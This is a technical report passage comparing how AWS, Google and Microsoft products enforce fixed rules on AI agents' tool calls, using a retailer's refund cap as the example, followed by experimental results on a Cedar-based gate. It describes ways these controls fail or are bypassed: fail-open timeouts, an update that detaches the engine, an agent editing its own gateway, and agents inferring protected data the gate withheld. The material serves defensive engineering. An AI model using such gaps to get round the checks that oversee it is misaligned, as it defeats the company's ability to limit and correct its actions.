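An engine left in log-only mode does not block any calls, but its traces still show denials, so someone who reads only the decisions may think the gateway refused the calls. A team that starts a trial in log-only mode should set an end date for it.

An administrator can also remove the engine by accident when updating a gateway. AWS's reference page *update_gateway* lists the gateway's identifier, name, role and type of authentication as required, but the policy engine is optional, so an update that omits it is valid. But mgbec found that the operation replaces the whole configuration, so leaving out the engine removes it. PolicyLayer's *gateway_update* reproduces a similar note from AWS's management tool, which says that an update needs all the fields from the call that created the gateway.

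mgbec lost interceptors this way, not a policy engine, and AWS's reference doesn't warn of either outcome. But if the operation treats all optional fields alike, an administrator who changes a gateway's description and leaves out the engine would detach it. Default deny wouldn't help, because the engine is what applies it. The gateway would presumably forward every call from an authenticated caller.

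The example in AWS's *Update existing gateway with Policy Engine* resends the role, protocol and authentication settings when it attaches an engine, which is consistent with mgbec's account. The example has no interceptors, so an administrator who copied it for a gateway with interceptors could remove them. It also differs slightly from the reference, since the command-line version omits the required gateway name and the Python version uses `gatewayId` instead of `gatewayIdentifier`.

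The risk grows when two programs manage the same gateway. mgbec creates the gateway with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from a written description, and then runs a script that attaches the policy engine and interceptor. Terraform and the script can each erase the other's settings. mgbec deals with this by always running the script last. If a colleague later runs Terraform alone, the gateway might operate without its rules until someone runs the script again.

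An administrator can catch most of these mistakes by testing the gateway after every update with a call that the rules should deny. If the gateway refuses the call with `AuthorizeActionException`, the engine is attached and in enforce mode. The test should use a harmless tool, because the tool will run if the check is missing. The test won't detect a missing interceptor unless the refusal depends on that interceptor.

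Since version 0.1.6, released in October 2026, OpenShell's gateways won't start without a form of authentication, according to Agent Security Index. AWS's reference, however, lists `NONE` as an authentication type for an AgentCore gateway. With that setting, policy rules have no verified user to check.

Finally, a company has to restrict who can change the gateway. PolicyLayer describes an MCP management tool that lets an AI agent, such as a coding assistant that sets up cloud services, update AgentCore gateways. If an agent can update the gateway that checks its own calls, one mistaken or injected request could remove the policy engine. The retailer should keep that permission out of the refund agent's role and require a person to approve changes that any other agent proposes.

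## Google's gateway rules

Google's Agent Gateway checks more of an agent's traffic than AgentCore's gateway does, but its access rules can test less about each call. An agent that uses the gateway sends every outgoing web request through it, including requests to the agent's own model. The access rules can't check a tool call's arguments, so an administrator can control which tools an agent uses but not, for example, how much money it refunds.

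Agent Gateway is part of Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. It became generally available on 18 June 2026, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). It is a separate product from Agentgateway, an open-source gateway.

### Traffic in two directions

Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* distinguishes client-to-agent traffic, which people and programs send to an agent, from agent-to-anywhere traffic, which an agent sends to tools, other agents and web services. The access rules cover only outgoing traffic, so they can block a refund agent from the payroll system but can't stop the wrong employee from using that agent. For incoming requests, a company can attach either Model Armor (Google's content filter) or the judge model described earlier, but not both.

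Each agent has a SPIFFE identity, which follows an open standard for identifying programs. The agent proves this identity to the gateway with a certificate, so a prompt injection can't change it. But the identity is the agent's, not the user's, and Google's access rules, unlike AgentCore's, have no condition for the user. A retailer that wants different permissions for managers would need a second agent.

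The Agent Registry lists the agents, MCP servers and endpoints that a company has approved. An endpoint here is a web service, such as one of Google's own APIs. For each MCP server, the registry also lists the tools and some facts about them, such as whether a tool only reads data.

Another service, Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), makes the decision. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, a tutorial, follows an agent that answers questions from Data Commons, a collection of public data. When the agent calls a tool:

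1. The gateway authenticates the agent and reads the tool's name from the body of the request.
2. It looks up the tool in the registry.
3. It sends the facts to IAP, which compares them with the rules and returns allow or deny.
4. If IAP allows the call, the gateway runs any content filters or custom checks and then forwards it. Otherwise, it returns the HTTP error code 403.

The tutorial's rule allows `search_indicators`, which finds out what data exists, but not `get_observations`, which retrieves it. When asked to compare diabetes levels in Peru and Slovakia, the agent searches successfully, tries `get_observations`, and gives an incomplete answer. The log records two refused calls. It also records that the agent had just requested the list of tools, so Google's gateway apparently doesn't hide forbidden tools from that list, whereas AgentCore's gateway leaves them out.

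### A rule from start to finish

Suppose the retailer moves its refund tool behind Google's gateway. The newer kind of rule, described in Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, has these parts:

| Part | The retailer's rule |
|---|---|
| Source | The refund agent's identity |
| Effect | Allow |
| Permission | `resources.egressViaIAP`, the same in every rule |
| Condition | The destination is the refund server and the tool is `process_refund` |

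The administrator writes the condition in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for true-or-false tests. With the server's full name shortened, it looks like this:

```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.name == 'refund-server' &&
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.name == 'process_refund'
```

The rule has no separate field for the destination, so the administrator has to specify it in the condition. Without the first line, the rule would probably also match a tool called `process_refund` on any other registered server.

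IAP combines rules as Cedar does. Deny rules override allow rules, and IAP refuses any call that no rule allows. The retailer could turn off refunds during a fault by adding a deny rule with the same condition.

A rule that allows one tool can also block the connection to its server, because an agent sends the server several requests that name no tool, such as `initialize` and `tools/list`, before it calls one. The tutorial's rule, in an older format, therefore accepts either `search_indicators` or an empty tool name. It probably also allows requests for the documents and prompts that MCP servers can offer, since these name no tool either. An administrator who doesn't want this can add a test on the MCP method.

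Default deny also applies to services the agent uses in the background. In the tutorial, the agent needs separate rules for its model, the service that collects its traces, and a service that looks up project details. If a retailer wrote a rule only for refunds, the agent could not reach its model.

### What a condition can read

Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* lists the facts available for each kind of destination:

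| Destination | Facts a condition can read |
|---|---|
| Anything in the registry | Type, region and project |
| Another agent | Name |
| MCP server | Server name; MCP method; name of the tool, prompt or document; four annotations on the tool |
| Registered endpoint | Name |
| Unregistered destination | Host, path and HTTP method |

A condition can also test whether a destination is registered. The four annotations indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems such as the public internet.

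These annotations are only as reliable as whoever wrote them. In the tutorial, a script fetches the list of tools from the Data Commons server and saves it as a file for the registry. If another company's server describes a tool as read-only, a rule that allows read-only tools will allow it, whatever the tool does. The retailer's eligibility checker, which a developer later changed to pay out refunds, would still count as read-only until someone corrected the registry.

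Google recommends registering destinations because this allows finer control. Registration does so for MCP servers, but it makes the access rules less precise for ordinary web services. An administrator can limit an agent to reading pages under `/v1/statements` on an unregistered host, but can only allow or deny a registered endpoint as a whole. A separate authorization policy on the gateway can match paths.

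The host condition `host.endsWith('example.com')` matches `shop.example.com`, but it also matches `badexample.com`, which an attacker could register. Adding a dot before `example` prevents this. Rules can match tool names only exactly, so a rule has to list every tool it covers.

### Trying to write the $500 cap

To cap John's refunds, the condition would need a third line:

```
&& amount <= 500
```

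No attribute provides the amount. Every attribute in Google's table is text or true-or-false, so a condition has no number to compare with 500. The gateway reads the request body to find the tool's name, but it doesn't pass the amount, which is in the same body, to the rules.

The gateway's authorization policies have a field called `params`. In the examples in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, this field holds the names of permitted tools, such as `get_weather`, not their arguments.

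The retailer therefore has to put the cap somewhere else. One option is a service extension, through which the gateway sends a request to a server run by the customer and waits for a decision. The policy must use the profile `CONTENT_AUTHZ`, which includes the body of the request. The other profile, `REQUEST_AUTHZ`, relies on the headers. For a $900 refund, the extension would work as follows:

1. The gateway sends the tool call to the retailer's server.
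2. The server finds `process_refund` and the amount of 900 in the body.
3. It compares 900 with 500 and returns a denial.
4. The gateway blocks the call, and the refund tool never runs.

This check can be as deterministic as a Cedar rule, and the server could run Cedar itself. But the retailer has to write, run and secure the server, while in AgentCore the same cap takes one line of a rule. The gateway encrypts its connection to the server but doesn't validate the server's certificate, so Google advises keeping the server inside the company's private network. Otherwise, an attacker who could redirect the connection could approve every refund.

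The retailer could instead put the cap in the refund tool. This also covers calls that don't come through the gateway, but it has the drawbacks of spreading limits across many tools. A third option is to create two refund tools, one called `refund_up_to_500`, whose code rejects larger amounts, and one with no limit. Google's access rules can then give most agents only the first tool and reserve the second for the managers' agent. The tool's code still sets the limit, but an administrator can change which agents get which limit without editing that code.

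Google also suggests its judge model, described earlier, for financial limits.

### Older and newer policies

Google still documents two formats for these rules but recommends creating only the newer one, unified access policies. These policies became generally available on 31 August 2026.

| | Older allow policies | Unified access policies |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to | The registry or a destination in it | The project that contains the gateway |
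| Effects | Allow only; denials need a separate policy | Allow and deny rules together |
| Unregistered destinations | Can't name them | Can match host, path and HTTP method |

At Google's April 2026 conference, Hemrajani announced in *What's new in IAM* that allow and deny policies for agent identities were generally available. IAP for agents, which enforces these policies at the gateway, was still in preview. Hemrajani also wrote that unified policies would be able to require a person's approval for sensitive actions. The August release notes don't mention approvals, and the current description of a rule lists only two effects, allow and deny.

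Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* gives an example of the older format, which lets an agent use a tool called `GitHubTool` only if the tool is read-only. Part of its condition is:

```
api.getAttribute('iap.googleapis.com/mcp.tool.isReadOnly', false) == true
```

The `false` in the brackets is the default if the annotation is missing. A tool without the annotation therefore counts as able to change data, and the rule doesn't allow it. If the default were `true`, the rule would allow every version of the tool that lacked the annotation.

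Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* says that conditions in this format must use `getAttribute` and that the shorter form `request.mcp.toolName` is unsupported, but its example for tool names uses the shorter form. The example above is a better one for administrators to copy.

The two formats also treat unregistered destinations differently. If an administrator tries to attach an older policy to an unregistered server, the command fails with the error `NOT_FOUND`, which catches misspelled names early. A unified policy can allow an unregistered host, but IAP refuses the request unless a rule explicitly matches that host. A misspelled host name in the rule would probably go unnoticed until the agent's requests failed.

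Two settings can cause problems for a company that adopts the newer format. New organizations start with a constraint that prevents administrators from attaching unified policies until someone turns it off. The gateway's connection to IAP also has a version setting, which is `V1` in the tutorial that uses older policies and `V2` in Google's instructions for the newer ones.

### Dry run

Google's dry-run mode works like AgentCore's log-only mode for a whole engine. Dry-run mode is set on the gateway's connection to IAP, so an administrator apparently can't test one rule while enforcing the others.

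The gateway's log can mislead administrators during a dry run. In the tutorial, it marks requests to the model and the tracing service as `ALLOWED` before any rule permits them. `ALLOWED` evidently means the request went through, not that the rules would allow it. According to Google Cloud, the requests that IAP would have refused appear in Cloud Audit Logs, so administrators should check there before enforcing rules.

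The tutorial's dry-run configuration also sets `failOpen` to true, which lets requests through if IAP doesn't respond. This is reasonable in a trial that shouldn't block anything. For enforcement, the tutorial creates a new configuration with `failOpen` set to false. An administrator who reused the first file and deleted only the dry-run line would enforce the rules whenever IAP responded, but let every request through during an IAP outage.

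### Read-only access to Google's own tools

Google runs MCP servers for many of its own services, including the database service BigQuery. A company can restrict access to these servers without Agent Gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, each call needs two permissions, one to call MCP tools and one for the underlying data. A person with only one of these permissions can't read a BigQuery dataset through MCP.

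An IAM deny policy can take away the first permission in chosen cases. Google's example denies it to everyone when this condition is true:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The policy blocks every tool without the read-only annotation, including new ones. For example, an agent could still use a tool that lists database tables, but not one that deletes them. An administrator can attach the policy to a project, a folder of projects or the whole organization, so one rule can cover many agents.

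The policy blocks only calls through MCP. If an agent's identity also has permission to delete BigQuery tables, code that the agent runs could still delete one through BigQuery's ordinary interface. The company should remove that permission too.

These policies support fewer conditions than the gateway's rules. They can check the service, the tool's name, the read-only annotation and the ID of the application making the call. Allow policies can check only the service and the tool's name. No condition covers arguments, and none works on the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organizes a company's projects.

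### Quotas, delay and unsupported cases

Google publishes limits on the size of a gateway's configuration:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Registered resources per gateway | 5,000 |
| Registries per gateway | 2 |
| Custom authorization policies per outgoing gateway | 4 |

IAP, Model Armor and the judge model each appear to use one of the custom policies allowed under the third limit, so a gateway with all three would have room for only one of the retailer's own checks. Google doesn't guarantee the order in which policies with the same profile run, so the refund check should not depend on another check having run first.

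Google's documentation gives no figure for the delay that the gateway or IAP adds, and Google Cloud's quota page lists no limit on how many calls they can check per second. Other quotas may restrict traffic first. By default, agents in one project and region can receive 90 queries a minute. If each query led to ten tool calls, the gateway would check 15 calls a second, well below AgentCore's default quota of 200. Customers can ask Google to raise the query limit.

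The sample configurations give each extension one second to respond, so a call that goes through three slow checks in turn could wait almost three seconds and still succeed. Google recommends combining checks in one extension where possible, partly to reduce delay.

Google's gateway also supports agents in fewer places than AgentCore's, which accepts calls from agents running anywhere. It fully supports agents on Google's Agent Runtime and, for outgoing traffic only, those in Gemini Enterprise. Support for agents on Google's Kubernetes service, which runs programs in containers, entered preview in two regions on 12 November 2026. A version for Kubernetes clusters in other companies' clouds, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, is in limited preview, which customers must request to join.

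For agents it does cover, the gateway closes one gap described in the previous section. If an agent's code tries to post a customer list to a public website, the request goes through the gateway, and IAP refuses it unless a rule allows that site. But Google lists support only for HTTP-based traffic. The developer's store-credit function, which writes directly to a database, might use another protocol, and a function that works only on local files sends no request for the gateway to check. Since September 2026, a company can also route all of an agent's outgoing traffic through its private network and apply Google's network perimeter rules there.

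## Microsoft's controls on tool calls

Microsoft has no single counterpart to AgentCore Policy. Three of its products can test a tool call's arguments against a company's own rule before the tool runs, and each covers different agents. Copilot Studio, a product for building agents with little code, sends each proposed call to a security service the customer chooses. Azure API Management, a gateway for web services, can refuse calls to the MCP servers behind it. The open-source Agent Governance Toolkit runs inside an agent's program or at a gateway. A fourth product, the developer platform Microsoft Foundry, has guardrails that check tool calls with classifiers.

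| Control | Status | If no rule matches | If the check fails or is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's outside check | General availability planned for December 2025 | The outside service decides | The call runs by default |
| API Management | Offered in seven service tiers | The call goes through | A rule that causes an error stops the call |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Public preview | The rule's author sets a default | The toolkit's new policy layer denies the call |
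| Foundry guardrails on tool calls | Preview | The call goes through | Microsoft's overview doesn't cover this |

### Copilot Studio's outside check

A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio gave 10 December 2025 as this feature's general availability date, though Microsoft's setup page labels it a preview. Copilot Studio contacts the outside service before every tool call. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or a program the customer writes. The check covers only agents that use generative orchestration, in which a model chooses the tools, not the older "classic" agents.

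Microsoft's specification for these services lists what Copilot Studio sends. Suppose John's agent proposes a $900 refund. The relevant parts of the request would be:

```
{
  "toolDefinition": { "name": "process_refund" },
  "inputValues": { "orderId": "12345", "amount": 900 },
  "conversationMetadata": { "user": { "id": "john-guid" } }
}
```

The retailer's service compares 900 with 500 and replies:

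```
{
  "blockAction": true,
  "reason": "Refunds above $500 need a manager."
}
```

The full request also includes the user's message, recent chat history, the results of recent tool calls and the model's stated reason for choosing the tool. A service could compare the refund with the price that an earlier order lookup returned, which a plain Cedar rule can't do. The field for earlier results is `previousToolOutputs` in Microsoft's example but `previousToolsOutputs` in its reference table, so a developer should log a real request to check the name before writing such a rule. The user's ID is optional, so a rule about John should block any refund request that lacks an ID.

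Whether the decision is deterministic depends on the service that makes it. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* describes a commercial service that ignores the conversation and checks only the tool's name and arguments against the customer's rules. Microsoft (2026) promotes Defender for cases where an attacker manipulates an agent's tool calls without the agent's creator noticing.

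Microsoft gives the service 1,000 milliseconds to respond. If it takes longer, the agent treats the call as allowed and runs the tool. This weakens even a deterministic rule. Suppose the retailer's service misses the limit on 0.5% of calls, independently of one another. Someone who kept requesting a $900 refund would need 200 attempts on average to succeed (1 ÷ 0.005), and fewer if they could slow the service down.

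An administrator may be able to close this gap. In Microsoft's setup instructions, the "Set error behavior" option controls what happens when the service returns an error or doesn't respond in time. By default the agent continues, and the alternative is "Block the query". But according to a note just below that option, which doesn't mention the setting, the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second. An administrator who chooses to block should test the setting with a harmless tool and a service set to wait two seconds before responding.

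A block also works differently than in AgentCore, where the agent receives a refusal and can try something else. In Copilot Studio, the agent immediately stops processing and tells the user that their message is blocked. An agent whose $900 refund is blocked therefore can't hand the customer to a manager in the same turn.

An outside service also receives chat messages and tool results, which can contain customers' personal details. Microsoft warns that the provider may process or store this data in another region.

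### The $500 cap in API Management

Of these products, API Management is the most similar to AgentCore's gateway. According to Microsoft, it can turn the operations of an ordinary web service into MCP tools or act as a proxy for an existing MCP server. The agent then sends its tool calls to API Management, which applies the administrator's policies before forwarding them.

A policy here is an XML document that can contain conditions written in C#, a general programming language. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, published one that protects calls from an agent to its model. It verifies the agent's token, looks up the agent on a list of disabled agents, and returns error 403 if it finds a match. The same structure can cap refunds. This version, adapted for tool calls, leaves out the escape codes that XML needs for quotation marks and ampersands:

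```
<choose>
  <when condition="@{
    var call = context.Request.Body?
      .As<JObject>(preserveContent: true);
    return (string)call?["params"]?["name"] == "process_refund"
      && (decimal)call["params"]["arguments"]["amount"] > 500;
  }">
    <return-response>
      <set-status code="403" reason="Forbidden" />
    </return-response>
  </when>
</choose>
```

The condition reads the tool's name and the amount from the body of the MCP request. A $500 refund passes, but a request for $900 gets error 403 before it reaches the refund tool. The rule has to check the tool's name because policies currently apply to every tool on an MCP server. To limit the permission to John, the administrator would add a check on a claim in his token, which works only if the agent passes that token on.

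The comparison is deterministic, but the policy has no default deny. If no `when` condition is true, API Management forwards the call, so every caller who passes the token check can use a new tool on the same server. An administrator could add an `otherwise` branch that refuses everything else, but, as in Google's gateway, it would also refuse the requests that open a connection and list the tools unless the policy made exceptions for them.

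A refund call without an amount would cause an error in the condition, and API Management would stop the request. This outcome is safe, but it depends on how the author wrote the rule. C# conditions can do more than Cedar's, such as search an email for a phone number with a regular expression or examine every refund in a batch. However, Cedar's proofs aren't available for C# conditions, so the administrator has to rely on tests.

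According to Microsoft's *Expose REST API in API Management as an MCP server*, MCP servers created from ordinary web services support tools but not resources, which are documents an agent can read.

Microsoft has since released a second gateway. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that the new service governs access to models and MCP tools from different providers. The first 10,000 requests per gateway each month are free, and billing starts on 1 January 2027. Private networking is still in preview, which matters to a retailer that wants to keep its refund tool off the public internet. Baeke (2026), in *Notes of the week*, describes the service as a single governed path to both models and tools.

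### The $500 cap in the Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the toolkit on 2 April 2026 as seven packages that developers can install separately (Microsoft, 2026). One of them is a policy engine that intercepts an agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. For MCP tools, the toolkit sits between the agent and the tool servers and can allow a call, deny it or require approval.

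In June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which becomes the toolkit's policy layer in version 5.0. ACS is also in public preview. It defines eight points at which a program can check an agent, from startup to shutdown. The relevant one is `pre_tool_call`, just before a tool runs.

Microsoft argues that languages such as Cedar and Rego can decide a structured request but leave open when to consult them, which facts to collect and how to carry out the decision. ACS supplies these parts in a file called a manifest. Microsoft's example stops an agent from emailing people outside the company. Adapted for refunds, the main part of the manifest is:

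```
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:                        # just before a tool runs
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"  # where to find the tool's name
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"   # what the policy examines
    policy_target_kind: tool_args
    policy:
      id: refund_policy                 # defined below
policies:
  refund_policy:
    query: data.refund_agent.verdict    # the result to read
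    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy                    # folder with the Rego code
```

The manifest directs ACS to evaluate a Rego policy on the arguments of each call. That policy could look like this, assuming that it returns its decision in the form Microsoft's sample programs read:

```
package refund_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.tool.name == "process_refund"
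  input.snapshot.user == "John"
  input.policy_target.value.amount <= 500
}

verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
  input.tool.name == "process_refund"
  input.snapshot.user == "John"
  input.policy_target.value.amount > 500
}
```

John's $200 refund goes through. His $900 refund gets the verdict `escalate`, which the program can use to send the request to a manager. AgentCore can only allow or deny a call. If Maria asks for $200, neither rule matches and the first line denies the call. The policy's author has to include that line, whereas Cedar denies calls by default.

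The name "John" comes from the snapshot, a set of facts that the host (the program running the agent) sends with each call. ACS stores nothing between calls, so the snapshot must also include anything a rule needs from earlier in the session. For a limit of $3,000 a day, the host would keep the running total and the rule would add the new amount to it. AgentCore keeps this record itself, but with ACS a bug in the host's bookkeeping can cause a correct rule to produce the wrong decision.

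A snapshot can include more than a Dogwood history does, such as the sensitivity of the documents an agent has read. In Microsoft's example, an agent uses a token for the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary, which is harmless unless the agent has already opened a confidential document. ACS can compare labels on data with a clearance level for each tool, so a rule could block the post only if the agent has opened such a document. This resembles Tether's approach, but the host has to supply the labels and keep them accurate.

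Microsoft's project documentation describes ACS as deterministic and fail-closed, meaning that ACS refuses the action if the policy can't run or returns an invalid verdict. A manifest can also have classifiers or judge models supply evidence. The decision is then deterministic only for the same evidence, as with AWS's guardrail conditions.

The bigger weakness is that ACS relies on the host to call it and enforce its verdict. If a developer adds a refund function and forgets the check, the fail-closed design doesn't help, because ACS never receives the call. One remedy is to move the check out of the agent's program. The open-source gateway agentgateway (2026), which is unrelated to Google's product, can apply the toolkit's checks before and after each MCP tool call. A developer then can't skip the check by accident unless the agent has another route to the tool.

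Evaluation should take very little time. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a summary of the project, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds (12 microseconds) for a single rule and a capacity of 35,000 concurrent operations per second. The median is close to the 4 to 11 microseconds in the Cedar benchmark, though the figures come from different tests. Both times are for the engine alone.

### Guardrails in Foundry

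Foundry's guardrails can inspect a tool call before it runs and the tool's response afterwards, but only for agents built in Foundry's own Agent Service. An administrator selects a risk, the stage at which to check for it and the action to take (Microsoft, *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, 2026). The risks listed in Microsoft's overview include violence, prompt attacks and personal information. Classifiers detect these risks, and none of the options compares an amount with a number such as 500.

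One risk, Task Adherence, is in preview. Judging by its name, it checks whether a call fits the user's task, like the user-intent check in Google's judge. It might catch a refund the customer never asked for, but it doesn't set a spending limit.

The settings are easy to misread. The overview labels the "Low" severity setting least restrictive, but it blocks the most because it flags everything of low severity and above. An agent's guardrail completely replaces its model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's message and the final answer but not in tool calls, so Foundry doesn't scan tool calls for violence. Some preview risks aren't supported for agents, so they have no effect in an agent's guardrail, although an administrator can still add them.

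*What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) reported on 24 November that guardrails with custom rules were in private preview. If these rules can read a tool's arguments as numbers, Foundry could enforce the refund cap itself.

Until then, Foundry's deterministic controls apply to whole tools. According to Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, a company can set policies that restrict its agents to approved types of tool and approved MCP servers. A developer can also set `allowed_tools` and `require_approval` for an MCP server, according to Wiggers. Requiring approval for the refund tool would let a person block a $900 refund, but a person would have to approve the $20 refunds too.

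### Identity controls and the time they take

Conditional Access rules in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, help determine whether an agent can get a token, but they don't test the arguments of the calls the agent then makes. Agent 365, which Microsoft launched in May 2026, keeps a register of a company's agents and their owners, tools and risks. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that new Microsoft features assess each agent's risk and can block the agent from making changes, require a person to intervene or shut the agent down. These measures respond to an agent's overall risk, so they are poorly suited to allowing a $200 refund while refusing a $900 one.

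Identity controls can also be slow to take effect. Wiggers built a small insurance-claims agent, removed its permission to read a storage account while it was running, and tried a read every ten seconds. Six more reads succeeded before access ended, 60 seconds after the removal. According to Microsoft's documentation, such changes can take up to ten minutes. A misled agent that issued a $500 refund every six seconds could pay out $5,000 under the cap in one minute and $50,000 in ten. Disabling an agent's Entra identity blocks new tokens, but Microsoft doesn't promise that it stops calls already in progress.

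Wiggers therefore recommends a control in the path of the requests. The published policy blocks any agent on its list of disabled agents from reaching its model, so the agent can't propose further tool calls, including calls to functions in its own program. A call the model has already proposed can still run.

The same policy limits each task to 25,000 tokens an hour, but the agent's program supplies the task's ID, so it can reset the count by supplying a new one. AWS's session limits have the same weakness. A separate limit of 10,000 tokens a minute is tied to the agent's verified identity, which the program can't change.

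### One rule for every agent

Microsoft is building a common framework around these controls. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes an architecture with nine governance domains and four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. Microsoft is also extending Entra identities to agents on other platforms, including Amazon's AgentCore and Google's Vertex AI, and plans to finish in December (Microsoft, 2026). An administrator can then find a company's agents in one inventory. But a shared identity doesn't include a refund limit, and the Cedar rule for John still applies only at the AgentCore gateway.

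Suppose the retailer has one refund agent in Copilot Studio, another in Foundry and a third in its own Python program. If it uses each product's own controls, it needs a rule in an outside service for the Copilot Studio agent and a Rego policy for the Python agent. It can't yet write the refund cap in Foundry's generally available guardrails. Someone who raises the cap to $600 has to change it everywhere it's written.

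ACS could reduce the duplication. Microsoft's sample manifest gives the same verdict in Python and Node.js programs, and its tests check that the .NET and Rust versions agree. The retailer could also write a small service that receives Copilot Studio's requests, converts them to the ACS format and evaluates the same Rego policy. One file would then hold the limit for two of the agents. The two agents would still handle failures differently, since ACS denies a call it can't evaluate, while Copilot Studio by default runs a tool if the service responds late.

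For the refund cap, a shared gateway is simpler. The retailer can put the refund tool behind API Management, have all three agents call it there, and give the refund system's key only to the gateway. One rule then covers every refund, whichever product runs the agent. This arrangement doesn't suit rules that depend on the conversation, because the gateway receives only the call. It also doesn't suit rules about tools that run inside the agent's own program.

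## What experiments show about safety and lost work

No one appears to have published an independent test of AgentCore Policy or of Google's or Microsoft's engines. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, Mascellino (2026) reports security flaws in AgentCore's software development kit, not its policy engine. The available evidence comes from research systems that also check tool calls with fixed rules outside the model. Experiments on these systems have measured how many forbidden actions and how much legitimate work the rules stop.

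### A Cedar gate in front of company records

The system closest to AgentCore is Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, which uses Cedar. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe it in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a production version, but they tested a simplified prototype, which they have released.

Cedar rules decide whether a call may go ahead, as in AgentCore, but this gate can also edit requests and responses. It can narrow a search before it reaches the database, drop records from the results, remove fields, and mask passwords in the remaining text. An allow-or-deny engine can't do this, so a customer on AgentCore would have to write an interceptor.

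The agents worked with simulated versions of Jira, which tracks a team's tasks, and ServiceNow, which handles support requests. Each of the 17 test conditions paired one of four models with one set of protections. The agents attempted each of 71 tasks three times under every condition, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompts and agents with the same prompts plus the gate.

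A trial counted as a trace failure if its record showed that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and gate |
|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
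| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Completion both safe and useful | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules mainly affected what the agents wrote in their answers. Without the rules, 27.5% of answers contained an exact protected value. Protected data reached the model almost as often with the rules (52.1%) as without them (55.1%).

The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% is 57.4 points, but Millstone and colleagues base their conclusions on a smaller figure, 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The 71 tasks belong to 35 scenarios, one of which has 12 tasks while 23 have one each. The smaller figure gives each scenario equal weight, so it better shows how the gate performs across different situations. The gate did better in 23 of the 34 scenarios with usable data and tied in the other 11.

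These results probably overstate what an allow-or-deny engine would achieve. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers added the gate's features in stages:

| Protection, added to the prompt rules | Trace failures |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Refusing calls, narrowing searches and filtering records | 53.3% |
| Also removing fields | 30.6% |
| Also masking fields and blocking forbidden edits | 11.4% |
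| Also masking sensitive patterns in text | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came after the first stage, and even that stage does more than allow or deny calls. AgentCore could prevent the same leaks by refusing every call that returns a protected field, but the agent would then lose the rest of the record too. An allow-or-deny engine is better suited to stopping forbidden changes, which went through in only 5.5% of the main trials run without the gate. Millstone and colleagues compare their design with AgentCore Policy using only AWS's documentation. They note that Dogwood can use the history of calls, but their prototype can't.

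The gate also reduced trace failures when a model played an attacker and rephrased its requests after each refusal. Failures occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs without the gate and 2 of 227 with it.

### Less work finished, more of it safe

The gate reduced the share of fulfilled tasks by 18 percentage points but increased the share of safe and useful completions. Both results are possible because a task counted as fulfilled if the agent did what the user asked, even if the policy prohibited it. A safe and useful completion also had to avoid any trace failure and not reveal a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

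Out of 100 typical trials, agents without the gate fulfilled 79 tasks, but only 22 trials met the stricter standard. With the gate, agents fulfilled 61 tasks, and 59 trials met the stricter standard. When each scenario counted equally, the gain on that standard was 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2).

The tasks themselves explain most of the lost work:

| What the gate should do | Tasks | Fulfilled with the gate |
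|---|---|---|
| Allow the call unchanged | 5 | 90.0% |
| Allow it after editing | 54 | 71.7% |
| Refuse it or hold it for approval | 12 | 0% |

The overall 60.9% is the weighted average of the last column. The 12 tasks in the last row are 17% of the total, so they can account for at most 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. Ten of them were forbidden requests, which the gate was meant to refuse. The other two needed an approval that the prototype had no way to act on.

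The study doesn't show how often such a gate would obstruct ordinary work, because Millstone and colleagues chose tasks on which the policy should act, and the five tasks that should pass unchanged are too few to estimate a rate of wrongful refusals.

Language models judged whether each task was fulfilled, without human checks. The gain in safe and useful completions was 19.1 points with a second judge model, instead of 21.8. A fault in the simulated databases affected 116 of the main trials, but excluding those trials changed the reduction in trace failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

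### Facts that agents worked out for themselves

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gate, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the gate had kept from it. The agent had guessed the address from other information it was allowed to see. In another trial, an agent learned about a hidden field by running searches on it and checking how many records matched. The gate removed the field from the results but still returned the number of matches.

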